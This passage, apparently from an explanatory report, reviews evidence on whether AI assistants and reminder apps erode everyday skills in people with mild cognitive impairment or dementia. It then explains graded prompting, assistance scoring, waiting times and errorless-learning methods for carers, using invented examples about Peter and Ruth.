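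Participants reported that they were better at remembering everyday plans by the end of the trial. On tasks that the researchers set, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days, their average score was 52%. They did better with the reminder app in the first week and with the voice recorder in the fourth. People who used either app more also improved more at instrumental activities, according to their care partners, but people who are doing well may find it easier to use an app. The trial shows that people with mild impairment can learn to use these aids, but because every group had an app, it can't show what they would have managed alone.

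Two smaller studies also found that people did more with a digital aid. *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten people with mild impairment or mild dementia completed more tasks in a laboratory when a phone prompted them. The review *Metamemory* describes a trial in which 22 people with Alzheimer's disease used either a phone calendar or a paper one, and those with the phone missed fewer planned events.

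These results matter for the second premise because an assistant can only take away practice that the person would otherwise have had. If Peter would have forgotten the electricity bill, a reminder gives him a chance to pay it. It does take away his practice at remembering unprompted, but he was already failing at that.

The longest trial found no sign of harm to everyday function. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden for 18 months, each with a family member or other informal carer, in *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*. Half received a tablet app with reminders for medicines and appointments, memory games and photographs. On a 0-to-8 scale of instrumental activities of daily living, both groups fell from about 6.7 to about 5.9. The app group ended 0.05 points lower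 (95% confidence interval: 0.30 lower to 0.21 higher). MMSE scores did not differ significantly either.

A large harm from this app is therefore unlikely, but the trial was a weak test of that. About 40% of participants dropped out, and half of the users opened the app at most 125 times in the first year, about once every three days. The researchers also rated people's function while they still had the app, which could have hidden some loss of unaided ability.

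The benefits were slight as well. People with the app were no better at taking their medicines. Their quality of life was 0.75 points higher on a scale from 13 to 52, but this difference was not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had originally planned (p = 0.45).

A more intensive system also left everyday function about the same. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program Delivered via Digital Voice Assistants*, Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) randomised 30 people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Half had an Amazon Alexa device that gave 7 to 52 personal prompts a week, towards goals such as attending a club or taking medicine. After 12 weeks, the Alexa group reported using more memory strategies than the comparison group, but their care partners saw no difference in daily activities. With 15 people in each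 group, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Participants kept their devices afterwards, so this trial did not test them without the prompts either.

### Whether something else replaces the practice

Peter might spend the time he saves on a crossword or a phone call to his daughter. Using technology may itself be mental exercise too. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 observational studies of 411,430 adults with an average age of about 69. People who used digital technology had much lower odds of cognitive impairment than people who did not (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that followed people over time, users also had a lower rate of cognitive decline (hazard ratio 0.74).

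The association between using technology and less cognitive decline held after Benge and Scullin accounted for wealth, education and health. If offloading to machines generally wore out the mind, one would expect people who use technology to decline more. The hopeful explanation, which they call "technological reserve", is that using technology leads people to do things that preserve their thinking.

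The causation could also run the other way, because someone whose memory is starting to fail may give up on computers. Benge told Scientific American, "Correlation is not causation." Following people over time only partly addresses this problem, because the studies lasted about six years on average and Alzheimer's disease can develop for longer than that before diagnosis.

In the American cohort study *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, older people who took up online shopping or banking declined more slowly in orientation, which is knowing the date and similar facts. Those who stopped shopping online had faster memory decline. These findings fit the idea that such activities protect the brain, but they fit equally well if people give up online shopping because their memory is getting worse.

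The technology in the meta-analysis was also unlike an AI agent. According to UT Austin, Benge's university, it covered the everyday use of technology by the generation that first encountered computers, smartphones and the internet as adults. Using these takes effort. Someone who banks online has to find the right page, remember a password, compare the amount with last month's and notice if it looks wrong. An agent can do all of this for them. If that effort is what protects people, the meta-analysis's reassuring findings about computers are a reason to worry about agents.

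#### Conversation as exercise

An assistant that pays Peter's bills for him might still exercise his mind by talking with him. The main evidence that conversation can help comes from the I-CONECT trial, in which trained interviewers held video conversations with socially isolated older people four times a week for six months, then twice a week for another six. The trial enrolled 186 people with normal cognition or mild impairment.

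The pandemic disrupted the trial, so the main result comes from only 56 people, 31 of them with mild cognitive impairment. After six months, those who had the conversations scored 1.75 points higher than the others on a 30-point test of thinking. Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?* gives the effect size as 0.73, which is large. An effect that large in so few people is likely to shrink in a bigger trial.

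Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT)*, estimate that the 30% of participants who responded best delayed their decline by six months or more. This estimate is a poor guide to what a typical person can expect. They also found that participants with mild impairment became more likely to contact friends, so some of the benefit may have come from a fuller social life, which a chatbot might not provide.

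Hong, Zheng and colleagues (*AI-CONECT*, 2025) have built a chatbot on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to hold the same type of conversation. Whether it would have the same effect is unknown. Chan, Ng and Liu (*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots, only 8 of them randomised. They found no adequately large trial comparing a language-model system with usual care, and no randomised result at low risk of bias.

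Some individual results in the review are encouraging. In a study of 80 people, an automated telephone service improved memory, though not attention or language. In another study, ten residents of long-term care talked to a system for almost 54 minutes per session after developers upgraded it to GPT-3.5, compared with under three minutes before. The residents evidently enjoyed talking to it, but longer conversations don't show that their thinking improved.

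*Impact of Chatbot-Based Cognitive Training on Cognitive Function and White Matter Integrity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 older people who had no impairment. One group did memory, calculation and language exercises through a chatbot for half an hour a day, five days a week, while the other had a single lesson on preventing dementia. After 12 weeks, the chatbot group had improved more on a memory test (p = 0.04). This was one of six tests, and the researchers did not correct for that, so the result could easily be chance. The chatbot group's brain scans also showed less deterioration in a few connecting pathways. The trial took place in 2019 and 2020 and used set exercises, so it is weak evidence about free conversation with a modern assistant.

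Even if conversation keeps people sharper, it probably wouldn't replace the practice Peter has lost. Cash and colleagues point out that training mostly improves the task people train on, and chatting about his childhood doesn't give Peter practice at reading a bill. The third premise therefore seems likely to hold for that skill, even if his mental life as a whole stays as full as before. His exchanges with the agent may also amount to "Yes, pay it", which is nothing like the conversations in I-CONECT.

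### Whether the loss matters to the person

The experiments above measured whether people could still do a task alone, so they don't show whether Peter would care about losing the ability. Many people have forgotten how to do long division and don't miss it. Peter may be glad to forget how to pay bills if he has always hated doing it, but if he takes pride in running the household, he may feel the loss even if the bills are still paid on time.

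One practical reason to care is that checking a task takes much of the same knowledge as doing it. If Peter no longer knows what his electricity usually costs, he can approve the agent's payments but can't notice a wrong one.

Another risk is that he might become unable to use the assistant after he has lost the skill. A company can change or withdraw its product, and dementia can make a product harder to use. Chan and colleagues found that speech recognition failures were the most frequently reported technical problem in their 40 studies. If a man has let an assistant handle his money for five years and it can no longer recognize his speech, he is worse off than someone who kept using a simpler way to pay. This risk is smaller if a relative already knows how to step in.

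The loss matters less if the illness would soon have destroyed the skill anyway. Suppose Peter would have managed his bills for one more year, with a few costly mistakes. If he hands them over now, he gives up a year of a fading skill but avoids the mistakes. If he would have managed for another six years, he gives up much more. Doctors can't predict precisely how long one person will keep a skill, so the fourth premise is often the hardest to judge.

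### What dementia changes

A doctor whose detection rate has slipped can switch off the AI tool and practise again, but in three years Peter may not be able to recover a skill that way. Relearning gets harder as memory declines, so a lapse that would be temporary in a healthy adult could be permanent for him. This is the best reason to take the AI experiments seriously in dementia, even though the measured effects are modest.

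Decline also makes a disuse effect hard to see. In the trial by Ghani and colleagues, people lost almost a point out of 8 on instrumental activities in 18 months, with or without the app. If using an agent had lowered Peter's score by an extra fifth of a point over that time, neither he nor his family could have told that loss apart from the effects of his illness. Peter is also a poor judge of his own abilities, because cognitive impairment often makes it harder for people to notice their own mistakes. Even some healthy participants in the MIT research thought they were improving as they got worse.

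A small loss of ability can have large effects when someone is close to the limit of what they can do alone. A healthy adult who gets slightly worse at paperwork will still pay the gas bill, but Peter, who only just manages now, might no longer be able to. Giving up more readily, as some of Liu and colleagues' participants did, could also be a bigger problem for people with dementia, many of whom already have trouble getting started.

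Length of use may also matter. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even until the next day. The MIT research lasted four weeks. Someone who starts using an agent when they have mild impairment might use it for ten years. The harm could build up over that time, as the accountants' experience suggests, or level off after the first few weeks.

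Some differences between the experiments and daily life with dementia make the worry smaller. Most of the experiments involved new material or skills that people seldom use, like adding fractions, while many of the tasks that matter in dementia are old routines that rely on procedural memory. Struggling is also less useful to someone who can't remember afterwards what worked. The benefit a student may get from being left to work out a maths problem therefore may not carry over to Peter, who might only end up upset and with an unpaid bill.

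The combined evidence makes it plausible that a person with cognitive decline will lose some skill at a task if an agent always does the whole task for them. The case is stronger for paperwork than for washing or dressing, and stronger for a skill the person would otherwise have kept using for years. There is much less reason to expect reminders to cause harm, or to expect an agent to damage someone's thinking in general.

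### The missing withdrawal trial

No published trial appears to have given people with cognitive decline an AI assistant for everyday tasks, then taken it away and tested what they could still do alone. Such a trial would show whether their unaided ability had fallen.

The closest evidence is a trial of Kabochan, a talking companion robot, with 103 nursing home residents who had dementia. Chan and colleagues report that researchers introduced the robot, removed it and later brought it back. While the residents had the robot, their symptoms caused carers less distress. After researchers removed it, the residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and low mood, became more severe than those of the comparison group.

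Kabochan provided company and didn't do tasks, so this isn't evidence of lost skill. It shows that taking a device away can be upsetting, which would complicate any withdrawal trial. If Peter did badly at his bills the day after losing his agent, he might have forgotten how to pay them, or he might be flustered by the change. Testing him again a week or two later would help show which.

Trials now planned won't show whether AI assistants erode ability by doing tasks for people. The TechANS Lab's *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* describes a follow-up to Scullin's trial, in which 200 people will use either a reminder app or a paper system, with check-ups at three and six months. The trial compares two aids, so it won't show what either does to unaided memory. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive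 intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot*, plan to test a robot that gives memory training to people with mild impairment but doesn't take over their chores.

A direct test would randomly assign people with mild impairment to an agent that pays their bills, an assistant that prompts them as they pay the bills themselves, or neither. After a year, everyone would try to pay a practice bill alone. This would be easier to justify than the equivalent experiment with carers, because agents that take over such tasks are already on sale. Ghani and colleagues enrolled more than a thousand people with mild impairment, so recruiting enough participants should be possible.

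## Finding the least help that works

Alan can dress Ruth completely or leave her sitting on the bed, but either way he won't find out how much help she needs. Therapists and behavioural psychologists find this out with a procedure that a relative can follow too:

1. Choose a task that the person wants to do.
2. Break it into steps.
3. Watch the person do the task with no help.
4. On the next attempt, prompt only where they stall, starting with the weakest prompt.

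### Choosing a task and breaking it into steps

The test should use a task the person cares about, because otherwise they may not try. The task should also be familiar, since the aim is to find out what they still know how to do.

In *Using simple technology to prompt multistep tasks in the home*, Boyd, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that choosing a task can be difficult. They visited nine people with dementia at home and asked each of them, together with a carer, to pick an activity to work on. Some were no longer doing much at home, so they had little to choose from. It may be better to ask people in this position what they did before others took over.

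Psychologists call the written list of steps a task analysis. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) tested how finely to divide a task. Nine people with dementia washed their hands or made a sandwich at home while an iPad gave them instructions. The iPad gave either a single instruction ("Wash and dry your hands"), three instructions, or seven, from turning on the tap to turning it off.

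Carers rated whether each instruction had worked. For handwashing, 82% of instructions worked in the one-step version, 88% in the three-step version and 92% in the seven-step version. For the sandwich, the figures were 82%, 79% and 87%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The percentages are also hard to compare because a person following seven instructions has seven chances to get stuck. If each instruction worked 92% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work in only about 57% of attempts. The real figure is probably higher, because people with severe dementia failed more often, so failures would tend to occur in the same attempts. The figure for the single instruction could also be too high, since a carer could rate it as useful even if the person had skipped the soap.

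The carers' notes are more informative than the percentages. With one instruction, one person left the tap dripping and another needed help finding the towel. With seven, one woman wanted to rinse her hands before the iPad had reached that step. So it makes sense to watch with a detailed list but say aloud only the steps the person needs. Alan can then see that Ruth gets stuck at the soap, without reading her the other six steps every time.

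The list should also allow steps to be done in different orders. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer system that guides people as they wash their hands. The system has five essential steps, and people can turn on the water and take the soap in either order. If Alan's list for making tea allowed only one order, he would record a mistake whenever Ruth put the milk in first.

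### Watching with no help

Suppose Ruth wants to make tea. Alan puts out what she needs, asks her once to make it, and then keeps quiet. For each step, he notes whether she did it correctly, did it wrong or never started it, and roughly how long she paused. He stays close enough to take the kettle from her and steps in if she is in danger or getting upset.

Ruth should do this in her own kitchen. Boyd and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with dementia managed tasks better at home than in a laboratory. They also warn that people may become anxious when someone watches them, or may try to please the watcher, so Alan could dry the dishes while he watches her.

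Getting started is worth listing as a separate step. In another experiment by Cannings and colleagues, frequent alerts helped people with dementia keep going with a task, but carers often still had to get them to start. If Alan always says "Shall we have some tea?", he has given the first prompt before he starts taking notes.

### Least-to-most prompting

Least-to-most prompting means starting with the weakest prompt and strengthening it only if the person does not respond. Hanniffy and Kelly used four levels, which might go like this when someone stalls at brushing their teeth:

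1. Verbal. The helper says, "Pick up your toothbrush."
2. Verbal with gesture. The helper says it again and points to the toothbrush.
3. Model. The helper picks up another toothbrush to show the action.
4. Physical. The helper guides the person's hand to the toothbrush.

The helper waits three seconds after each prompt, stops prompting as soon as the person acts, and stays silent while they carry on alone. If the person stalls again, the helper goes back to spoken prompts, even if the last step needed physical guidance. Otherwise, one hard step would raise the level of help for the rest of the task.

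How prompts rank in strength varies somewhat between people and tasks. Cannings and colleagues gave 11 people with dementia a series of one-step tasks, such as drinking some water. Spoken instructions worked more often than a symbolic sound or silence, but success did not differ significantly between text, an icon and a photograph on the screen. When Boyd and colleagues asked people to sign a card and put it in a stamped envelope, written and spoken prompts worked better than photographs or videos. Some people tried to copy the hand pose in the photograph instead of doing the step.

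Words had no such advantage when five of the same people used a CD player, because a picture showed more clearly which of several similar silver buttons to press. A written note may also suit someone who is hard of hearing. Some carers in the study were surprised that their relatives, who no longer read for pleasure, could still read and follow a short instruction.

Spoken prompts can give more or less help. To get someone to turn on the tap, COACH's weaker prompt is "Can you turn the water on?" and its stronger one is "try turning the silver knobs", which leaves less for the person to work out. This range matters for an assistant in a phone or a pair of glasses, which can't guide anyone's hand. It can name the goal, then the action, then the object, but if the person is still stuck, it has to call someone.

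Results from Cannings and colleagues suggest that prompts work better when they name the object the person needs to use. Prompts to drink water, brush teeth or put on a mask worked about 80% of the time, but "Turn on the television" worked only 53%, perhaps because the person had to work out that they needed the remote control.

### Most-to-least prompting and fading

Most-to-least prompting starts with a strong prompt, such as a guiding hand, and gradually weakens it over later attempts, a process called fading. The aim is for the situation to prompt the next step, so that hearing the kettle click is enough for Ruth to pour.

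Hanniffy and Kelly recommend most-to-least prompting when the person lacks the skill and suggest least-to-most may be better when they have it but aren't using it. Someone who has never used a particular coffee machine can't act on "Put the capsule in", and would fail after several weak prompts before getting one that helped. But a person who has made tea for forty years may need only a word, so starting by guiding their hands would be far too much help.

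A helper can also fade a prompt by delaying it. Alan might show Ruth the switch on a new kettle immediately at first, then after two seconds, then after five, so that she has more time to press it before he helps. Psychologists call this time delay, a term they also use for the fixed wait between prompts in a least-to-most sequence.

One morning isn't enough to tell whether a familiar skill is lost or only unused, so it is reasonable to try least-to-most prompting for several days and change to most-to-least only at a step where the person keeps needing physical guidance. Hanniffy and Kelly also favour least-to-most prompting because it makes people work for the answer, which they say supports learning. Errorless learning takes a different approach, guiding people so that they don't make mistakes during practice.

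### Scoring the help that a person needs

Some clinical tests score the help a person needs to do a real task. The Executive Function Performance Test has people cook, telephone, take medicine and pay bills. On each task, the tester scores how much help the person needs with starting, organizing, ordering the steps, acting safely and finishing. Each of these five scores runs from 0 for no help to 5 if the tester has to do it, so the total over four tasks can reach 100. This test ranks a gesture as weaker help than a direct spoken instruction, whereas Hanniffy and Kelly start with words. A hint such as "What comes next?" is weaker than pointing, but "Press the red switch" may be stronger.

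The Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills covers 26 tasks, including moving about, self-care and managing money. The tester offers graded help only as the person needs it. Safety and the quality of the result are rated separately from independence, so someone who makes tea without help but leaves the gas on can be rated independent but unsafe.

Broader scales give less detail. *Hierarchy of Dysfunction Related to Dressing Performance in Stroke Patients* describes the FIM, a scale widely used in rehabilitation. A score of 7 means complete independence, 5 means supervision or setting things out, 3 means moderate assistance and 1 means total assistance. A nurse who sees a 3 for dressing knows roughly how much work to expect, but not whether the patient has trouble with the buttons or the sleeves.

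An assistance score is a total, over the steps of a task, of how strong a prompt each step needed. Families can make their own by giving each step 0 if the person does it unaided, 1 for a verbal prompt, 2 for a gesture, 3 for a model, 4 for physical guidance and 5 if someone else does it. In this invented example, Ruth makes tea in eight steps:

| Step | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the kettle | Ruth does it alone | 0 |
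| 2. Switch it on | Words don't work, so Alan repeats them and points to the switch | 2 |
| 3. Take out a mug | Ruth does it alone | 0 |
| 4. Put in a tea bag | Alan says, "Put a tea bag in the mug" | 1 |
| 5. Pour the water | Alan says, "Pour the water in" | 1 |
| 6. Take out the tea bag | Alan says, "Take the tea bag out" | 1 |
| 7. Open the milk | Words, pointing and a demonstration don't work, so Alan puts his hand over hers and they turn the cap together | 4 |
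| 8. Add the milk | Ruth does it alone | 0 |
| Total | | 9 out of 40 |

If Alan made the tea himself, the score would be 40. Ruth needs much less help than that, and nearly half of her 9 points come from the milk. She may no longer understand screw caps, or her grip may be too weak. Alan can find out by putting the milk in a jug. If she then pours it without help, her score falls to 5, even though her memory hasn't improved.

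The scores for each step are more useful than the total. Another person could get Ruth's total of 9 by needing a spoken prompt at seven steps and a gesture at the eighth. A voice assistant could give that person most of the help they need, but it would have to speak at nearly every step. Ruth needs only a spoken prompt at three steps, but she needs physical help or a jug with the milk.

The points aren't equal units either. Going from 0 to 1 may matter more to Alan than going from 1 to 2, because once a step needs even one word of help, someone or something has to be there to give it. Totals are comparable only if the list of steps stays the same, since splitting "pour the water" into three steps would add points even if Ruth hadn't changed.

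### How long to wait

If a helper waits three seconds between prompts and gets no response, they will be guiding the person's hand nine seconds after first speaking. That seems fast for someone with dementia, but ordinary care can be even faster.

In *Effects of care assistant communication style on communicative behaviours of residents* (Stanyon, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), researchers filmed three care assistants, each helping one resident with dementia to wash and dress. They measured the time from the end of an instruction until the resident responded or the assistant did something else. With usual care, this time averaged between 0 and 2.1 seconds. After the researchers trained the assistants to wait at least five seconds, the averages were 3.6, 2.3 and minus 0.7 seconds. The negative figure means that the next action typically began before the instruction had ended.

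These figures mix residents' responses with assistants' interruptions, so they don't show that residents need only two seconds to respond, though some did respond very quickly. Stanyon and colleagues suggest that longer waits may matter more in dementia with Lewy bodies, which often slows people's responses.

In the one-step experiment by Cannings and colleagues, carers recorded a success an average of 19 seconds after the start of the prompt that worked. That includes the time to do the task and tap the screen, so the person may have started moving much sooner. Still, a carer following a three-second rule might have given many of these people a stronger prompt before they had finished, or even begun.

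None of these studies compared shorter and longer waits, so three seconds is a convention that no one has shown to be best. For a harmless step, ten seconds is probably a better starting point. Alan should count from the end of his sentence and stop counting once Ruth moves towards the right object, however slowly. He can shorten the wait if she gets lost or upset. If she is near boiling water, he should step in before she makes a mistake.

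Waiting longer before each prompt adds little time. Ruth received nine prompts while making tea. If Alan had waited ten seconds instead of three before each one, the tea would have taken 63 seconds longer, or less if she had started moving by herself during some of the pauses. The Alzheimer's Association's *Dressing and Grooming* also advises carers to allow plenty of time, because rushing can cause anxiety and frustration.

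*AI Caretaker* (2026) describes a voice assistant for dementia care that took 3.24 seconds on average to reply. With a three-second rule, such a system could give Ruth a stronger prompt before it had processed her answer to the last one.

### Evidence that prompting helps

Care staff can learn this method quickly. Hanniffy and Kelly trained three healthcare assistants at a respite centre for people with dementia, using written instructions, demonstration, role-play and feedback. The assistants practised helping people stand up, take a drink and brush their teeth. The researchers staggered the start of the training to check whether each assistant improved only after being trained.

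A step counted as correct if the assistant gave the prompts in order with three-second waits, or let the person do it alone. The three assistants' average share of correct steps rose from 43% to 82% for standing, from 56% to 88% for drinking and from 61% to 97% for brushing teeth. Two weeks after training, scores were still at least 75%. The assistants also scored 90–100% for helping with a meal and 70–90% for helping someone put on a jumper, two tasks the training had not covered.

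The gains were large, but the study measured how staff behaved and didn't record whether the centre's guests, who changed often, did more for themselves. A staff member could score 100% with someone who needed physical guidance at every step. Three staff members are too few to show how well the training would work elsewhere, and they said that finding the time was a problem.

Other studies did measure residents. In *Increasing Engagement in Daily Activities by Older Adults with Dementia* (Engelman, Altus and Mathews, 1999), nursing assistants used prompts and praise, first on one work shift and then on another. All five residents became more engaged in daily activities. Engstrom and colleagues (2015) repeated and extended the procedure with people who had severe dementia, and engagement rose for three participants and modestly for a fourth. But engagement does not measure independence, since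 a person can take part eagerly with a great deal of help.

In 2003, Engelman's group taught nursing aides on a dementia unit to use less intrusive prompts when helping residents dress, and Hanniffy and Kelly based their sequence partly on that work. *Progressive Support for Activities of Daily Living for Persons Living With Dementia* (Prizer and Zimmerman, 2018) reviews research on helping people dress, use the toilet and eat. In the studies it covers, short spoken instructions and laying out clothes in the order they go on were both associated with better dressing and less need for assistance. None of the evidence on dressing was in the review's top grade, which includes randomised trials, but there was top-grade evidence that graded help reduces incontinence.

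Teaching staff to give graded help does not reliably produce a measurable benefit for residents. The review *Establishing the effectiveness of technology-enabled dementia education* describes a study in which residents' dressing improved more when staff trained on a video simulator, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Preserving the Activities of Daily Living Independence in Late Life*, Tsai, Jakobs and Landes (2020) tried a later version of this training, which added grooming, with ten pairs of nursing assistants and residents. The assistants' use of graded help improved by 10–30% for grooming, but not consistently for dressing.

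Recorded speech has produced some of the most encouraging results. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that in several studies, audio prompts helped people with dementia wash their hands, prepare breakfast or make coffee. In one small group, the gains lasted six months. People did more of the task while the prompts were available, which is valuable in itself, but this doesn't mean they could have done it without the prompts.

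Prompting can help some people do more of a task themselves, as the study by Rogers also suggested. The size of the benefit for a typical person is much less certain, as is whether any of it remains once the prompts stop.

### How it goes wrong

A common mistake is to use too many words. "Roll over and stay there for me while I wash and dry your back" gives the person several things to remember, and they may have forgotten the beginning by the end. Stanyon and colleagues compared how often three residents followed short, precise instructions and how often they followed vague, compound or question-like ones. The residents followed 42%, 76% and 49% of the short, precise instructions, and 19%, 24% and 24% of the others.

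Better wording probably explains only part of that gap. Assistants often said something like "Can you lift your foot for me so I can put your sock on?" while already lifting the foot, so the resident had no chance to comply. The share of direct instructions in a session didn't correlate with how often the resident complied. Even so, Christenson, Buchanan and colleagues (2011) also found in *Command Use and Compliance in Staff Communication with elderly Residents* that residents complied more often when instructions were clear, concise and feasible, and when assistants repeated them exactly. Rephrasing an instruction each time may give the person a new sentence to work out.

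A prompt may also fail because the helper gives it before they have the person's attention. When prompts failed in the one-step experiment, carers asked questions such as "What is on the iPad?" more often than they told the person what to do. Saying Ruth's name and waiting for her to look up may therefore be enough to make a weak prompt work. Reminding the person of the goal can also help. Some people in earlier tests of COACH forgot what they were doing and washed the towel or their face, so many of the later prompts began "you're washing your hands".

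Prompts that come too soon hide what the person can do. If Alan says "Now the tea bag" while Ruth is reaching for one, he will give her a 1 for a step she was doing alone. She may also learn to wait for his voice, and so come to depend on prompts rather than on having the task done for her. A prompt for a step that someone has already done can confuse them, according to earlier work that Boyd and colleagues cite. In their own study, though, at least three people got ahead of the instructions and still continued successfully.

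Refusal is easy to mistake for inability. Stanyon and colleagues counted any failure to start within five seconds as non-compliance, whether the resident hadn't understood, was still thinking or didn't want to. That rule is reasonable for research, but it would mislead Alan. If Ruth pushes the mug away because she would rather have coffee, he should write "declined" and give no score. If he works through the stronger prompts instead, he will move her hand against her will and record a 4.

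People may also hide that they are stuck. Boyd and colleagues saw participants change the subject or turn away from a task, sometimes to save face. Alan can offer the tea again later, or a different drink. If Ruth stalls at the same step on several days when she clearly wants tea, she probably can't do that step. If she objects only when they are in a hurry, the hurry is more likely the cause.

Clear instructions don't prevent every conflict. Buchanan, DeJager and colleagues found in *The relationship between instruction specificity and resistiveness to care* (2018) that vague instructions were more likely than clear ones to come before and after physical aggression, but that clear instructions were more likely to come before verbal agitation. Staff may give vaguer instructions to someone who is already fighting them, so the conflict may partly explain the wording. A person who shouts after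 a clear instruction may understand it and object to it.

Someone who manages the first five steps of a task but fails the last three may be tired, and may be able to finish in the morning or after a chance to sit down. Boyd and colleagues typically limited each visit to three short activities to avoid tiring people. An assessor who tests dressing, cooking and then bill-paying in one afternoon may badly underestimate the person's ability to pay bills.

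Ability also varies from day to day, so one attempt is a poor basis for deciding how much help to give. Suppose Ruth's tea scores over five days are 9, 7, 15, 8 and 10, and she slept badly before the 15. The middle score, 9, fairly represents a usual day. If Alan or an assistant took the 15 as her level and began there the next morning, she would get help she didn't need and have no chance to show that she could manage with less. Starting with the weakest prompt each day avoids this, and on a bad day she will still get stronger help within a minute.

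## Teaching a task with or without errors

Starting with the weakest prompt lets Ruth try a step by herself, but she may get it wrong. Most people can learn from a mistake because they remember it. If they press the wrong button on a new phone, they try another one next time. Ruth may not remember pressing anything, so she may press the same button again. Errorless learning avoids this by preventing mistakes during practice.

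### Why mistakes may stick

Explicit memory is conscious recollection, such as remembering that the red button cut off yesterday's call. Implicit memory affects what people do without conscious recollection, as when a word comes to mind more easily because they used it recently. Procedural memory is one kind of implicit memory. People with amnesia, a severe loss of memory for new events, often still have working implicit memory.

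In 1994, the psychologists Baddeley and Wilson proposed that implicit memory doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Giving a wrong answer makes it easier to give again, and a person who can't recall being corrected has no way to rule it out. All 16 people with amnesia in their experiment learned words better when the researchers kept them from making mistakes.

In *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, Page, Wilson and colleagues tested this idea with people who had memory problems after a head injury, stroke or other brain damage. For some words, the researcher gave the first two letters, such as BL, and let the person guess three times before revealing the answer, BLIND. For other words, the researcher gave the answer immediately. The person wrote down the answer in both cases. Later, the researcher gave the first two letters again and asked for the word the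 person had written down. Out of 6 words, people with severe impairment recalled an average of 1.9 learned without guessing and 0.7 learned with guessing. For people with moderate impairment, the averages were 3.3 and 1.2.

In a second experiment, people looked at a list of words and said which ones they had written down. Those with moderate impairment said yes to 76% of their own wrong guesses but only 11% of unrelated new words. For those with severe impairment, the figures were 50% and 9%. Some of this confusion arose because the wrong guesses began with the same letters as the answers. After learning without guessing, people with moderate impairment said yes to 37% of similar words that only other participants had guessed, and those with severe impairment said yes to 26%. So making the wrong guess seems to have roughly doubled the confusion.

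These participants were mostly much younger than people with dementia, their brain damage was stable, and they were learning words. The experiments make it plausible that mistakes made while learning also persist in dementia, but can't show how much this matters for learning to use a phone.

### An errorless session, step by step

The REDALI-DEM trial, which Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues (2017) describe in *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*, used errorless learning for everyday tasks. If a therapist taught Ruth to phone her sister by this method, a session would go like this:

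1. The therapist divides the call into steps: find the number, dial it, talk and hang up, and put the phone away.
2. She finds the number in the address book herself, explaining what she is doing.
3. She asks Ruth to find it and talks her through it.
4. If Ruth hesitates or her finger moves towards the wrong line, the therapist steps in before the mistake and shows her again. Ruth then repeats the step.
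5. Once Ruth has found the number correctly, the therapist demonstrates dialling.
6. They go through the rest of the call in the same way and stop after 30 minutes, however far they have got.

From the sixth session, the therapist may demonstrate and explain less, but she has to do more of both again as soon as Ruth seems unsure. The method is therefore similar to most-to-least prompting. The hard part for the teacher is recognizing a mistake before it happens.

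### Vanishing cues and spaced retrieval

Vanishing cues is one of two related techniques that make the person rely on memory a little more each time. The teacher shows a whole word and removes one letter after each successful recall. Someone learning which button opens the calendar might see CALENDAR, then CALENDA_, then CALEND__. If they get stuck, the teacher can put a letter back.

In spaced retrieval, the teacher gives the person a piece of information and asks for it after longer and longer intervals. If the person fails, the teacher corrects the error immediately and repeats the last interval at which the person succeeded (Roberts, 2013, *The benefits of errorless learning in mild cognitive impairment*).

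Suppose Alan has put up a whiteboard with the day's plans, and he wants Ruth to check it instead of asking him. He tells her, "To find out what's happening today, look at the whiteboard." Then he asks how she can find out what's happening today. In this invented schedule, he doubles the wait after each success:

| Wait before the question | Ruth's answer | What Alan does next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Waits 30 seconds |
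| 30 seconds | Right | Waits 1 minute |
| 1 minute | Right | Waits 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Right | Waits 4 minutes |
| 4 minutes | Wrong | Tells her the answer, has her say it back, and returns to 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Right | Tries 4 minutes again |
| 4 minutes | Right | Waits 8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | Right | Stops for the day |

After the wrong answer, Alan doesn't ask Ruth to try again, because that would risk a second mistake. If she failed at four minutes again, he could go back to two and then try three. The waits add up to about 22 minutes, which they can spend chatting or washing up. Ruth should also walk to the whiteboard each time she answers, since the aim is for her to use it.

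Both techniques allow some mistakes, so researchers disagree about whether to call them errorless. They are better suited to teaching particular useful facts than to improving memory in general. *Efficacy of the Ubiquitous Spaced Retrieval-based Memory Advancement and Rehabilitation Training (USMART)* reports a trial in which 50 people with mild cognitive impairment used a tablet program to practise spaced retrieval by themselves for four weeks. On one of the three main memory tests, recalling a word list, they improved by about half a standard deviation more than with usual care.

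### Why a small study and a large trial disagree

A pilot study by Kessels and Olde Hensken (2009) in *NeuroRehabilitation* produced the most striking result in favour of errorless learning in dementia. They taught an unfamiliar problem-solving task to 20 people with severe dementia, 20 with mild to moderate dementia and 20 without dementia. People received cues from the start in errorless learning, but only after a mistake in trial-and-error learning. The researchers then counted how many steps people could do without help, immediately and one to three days later.

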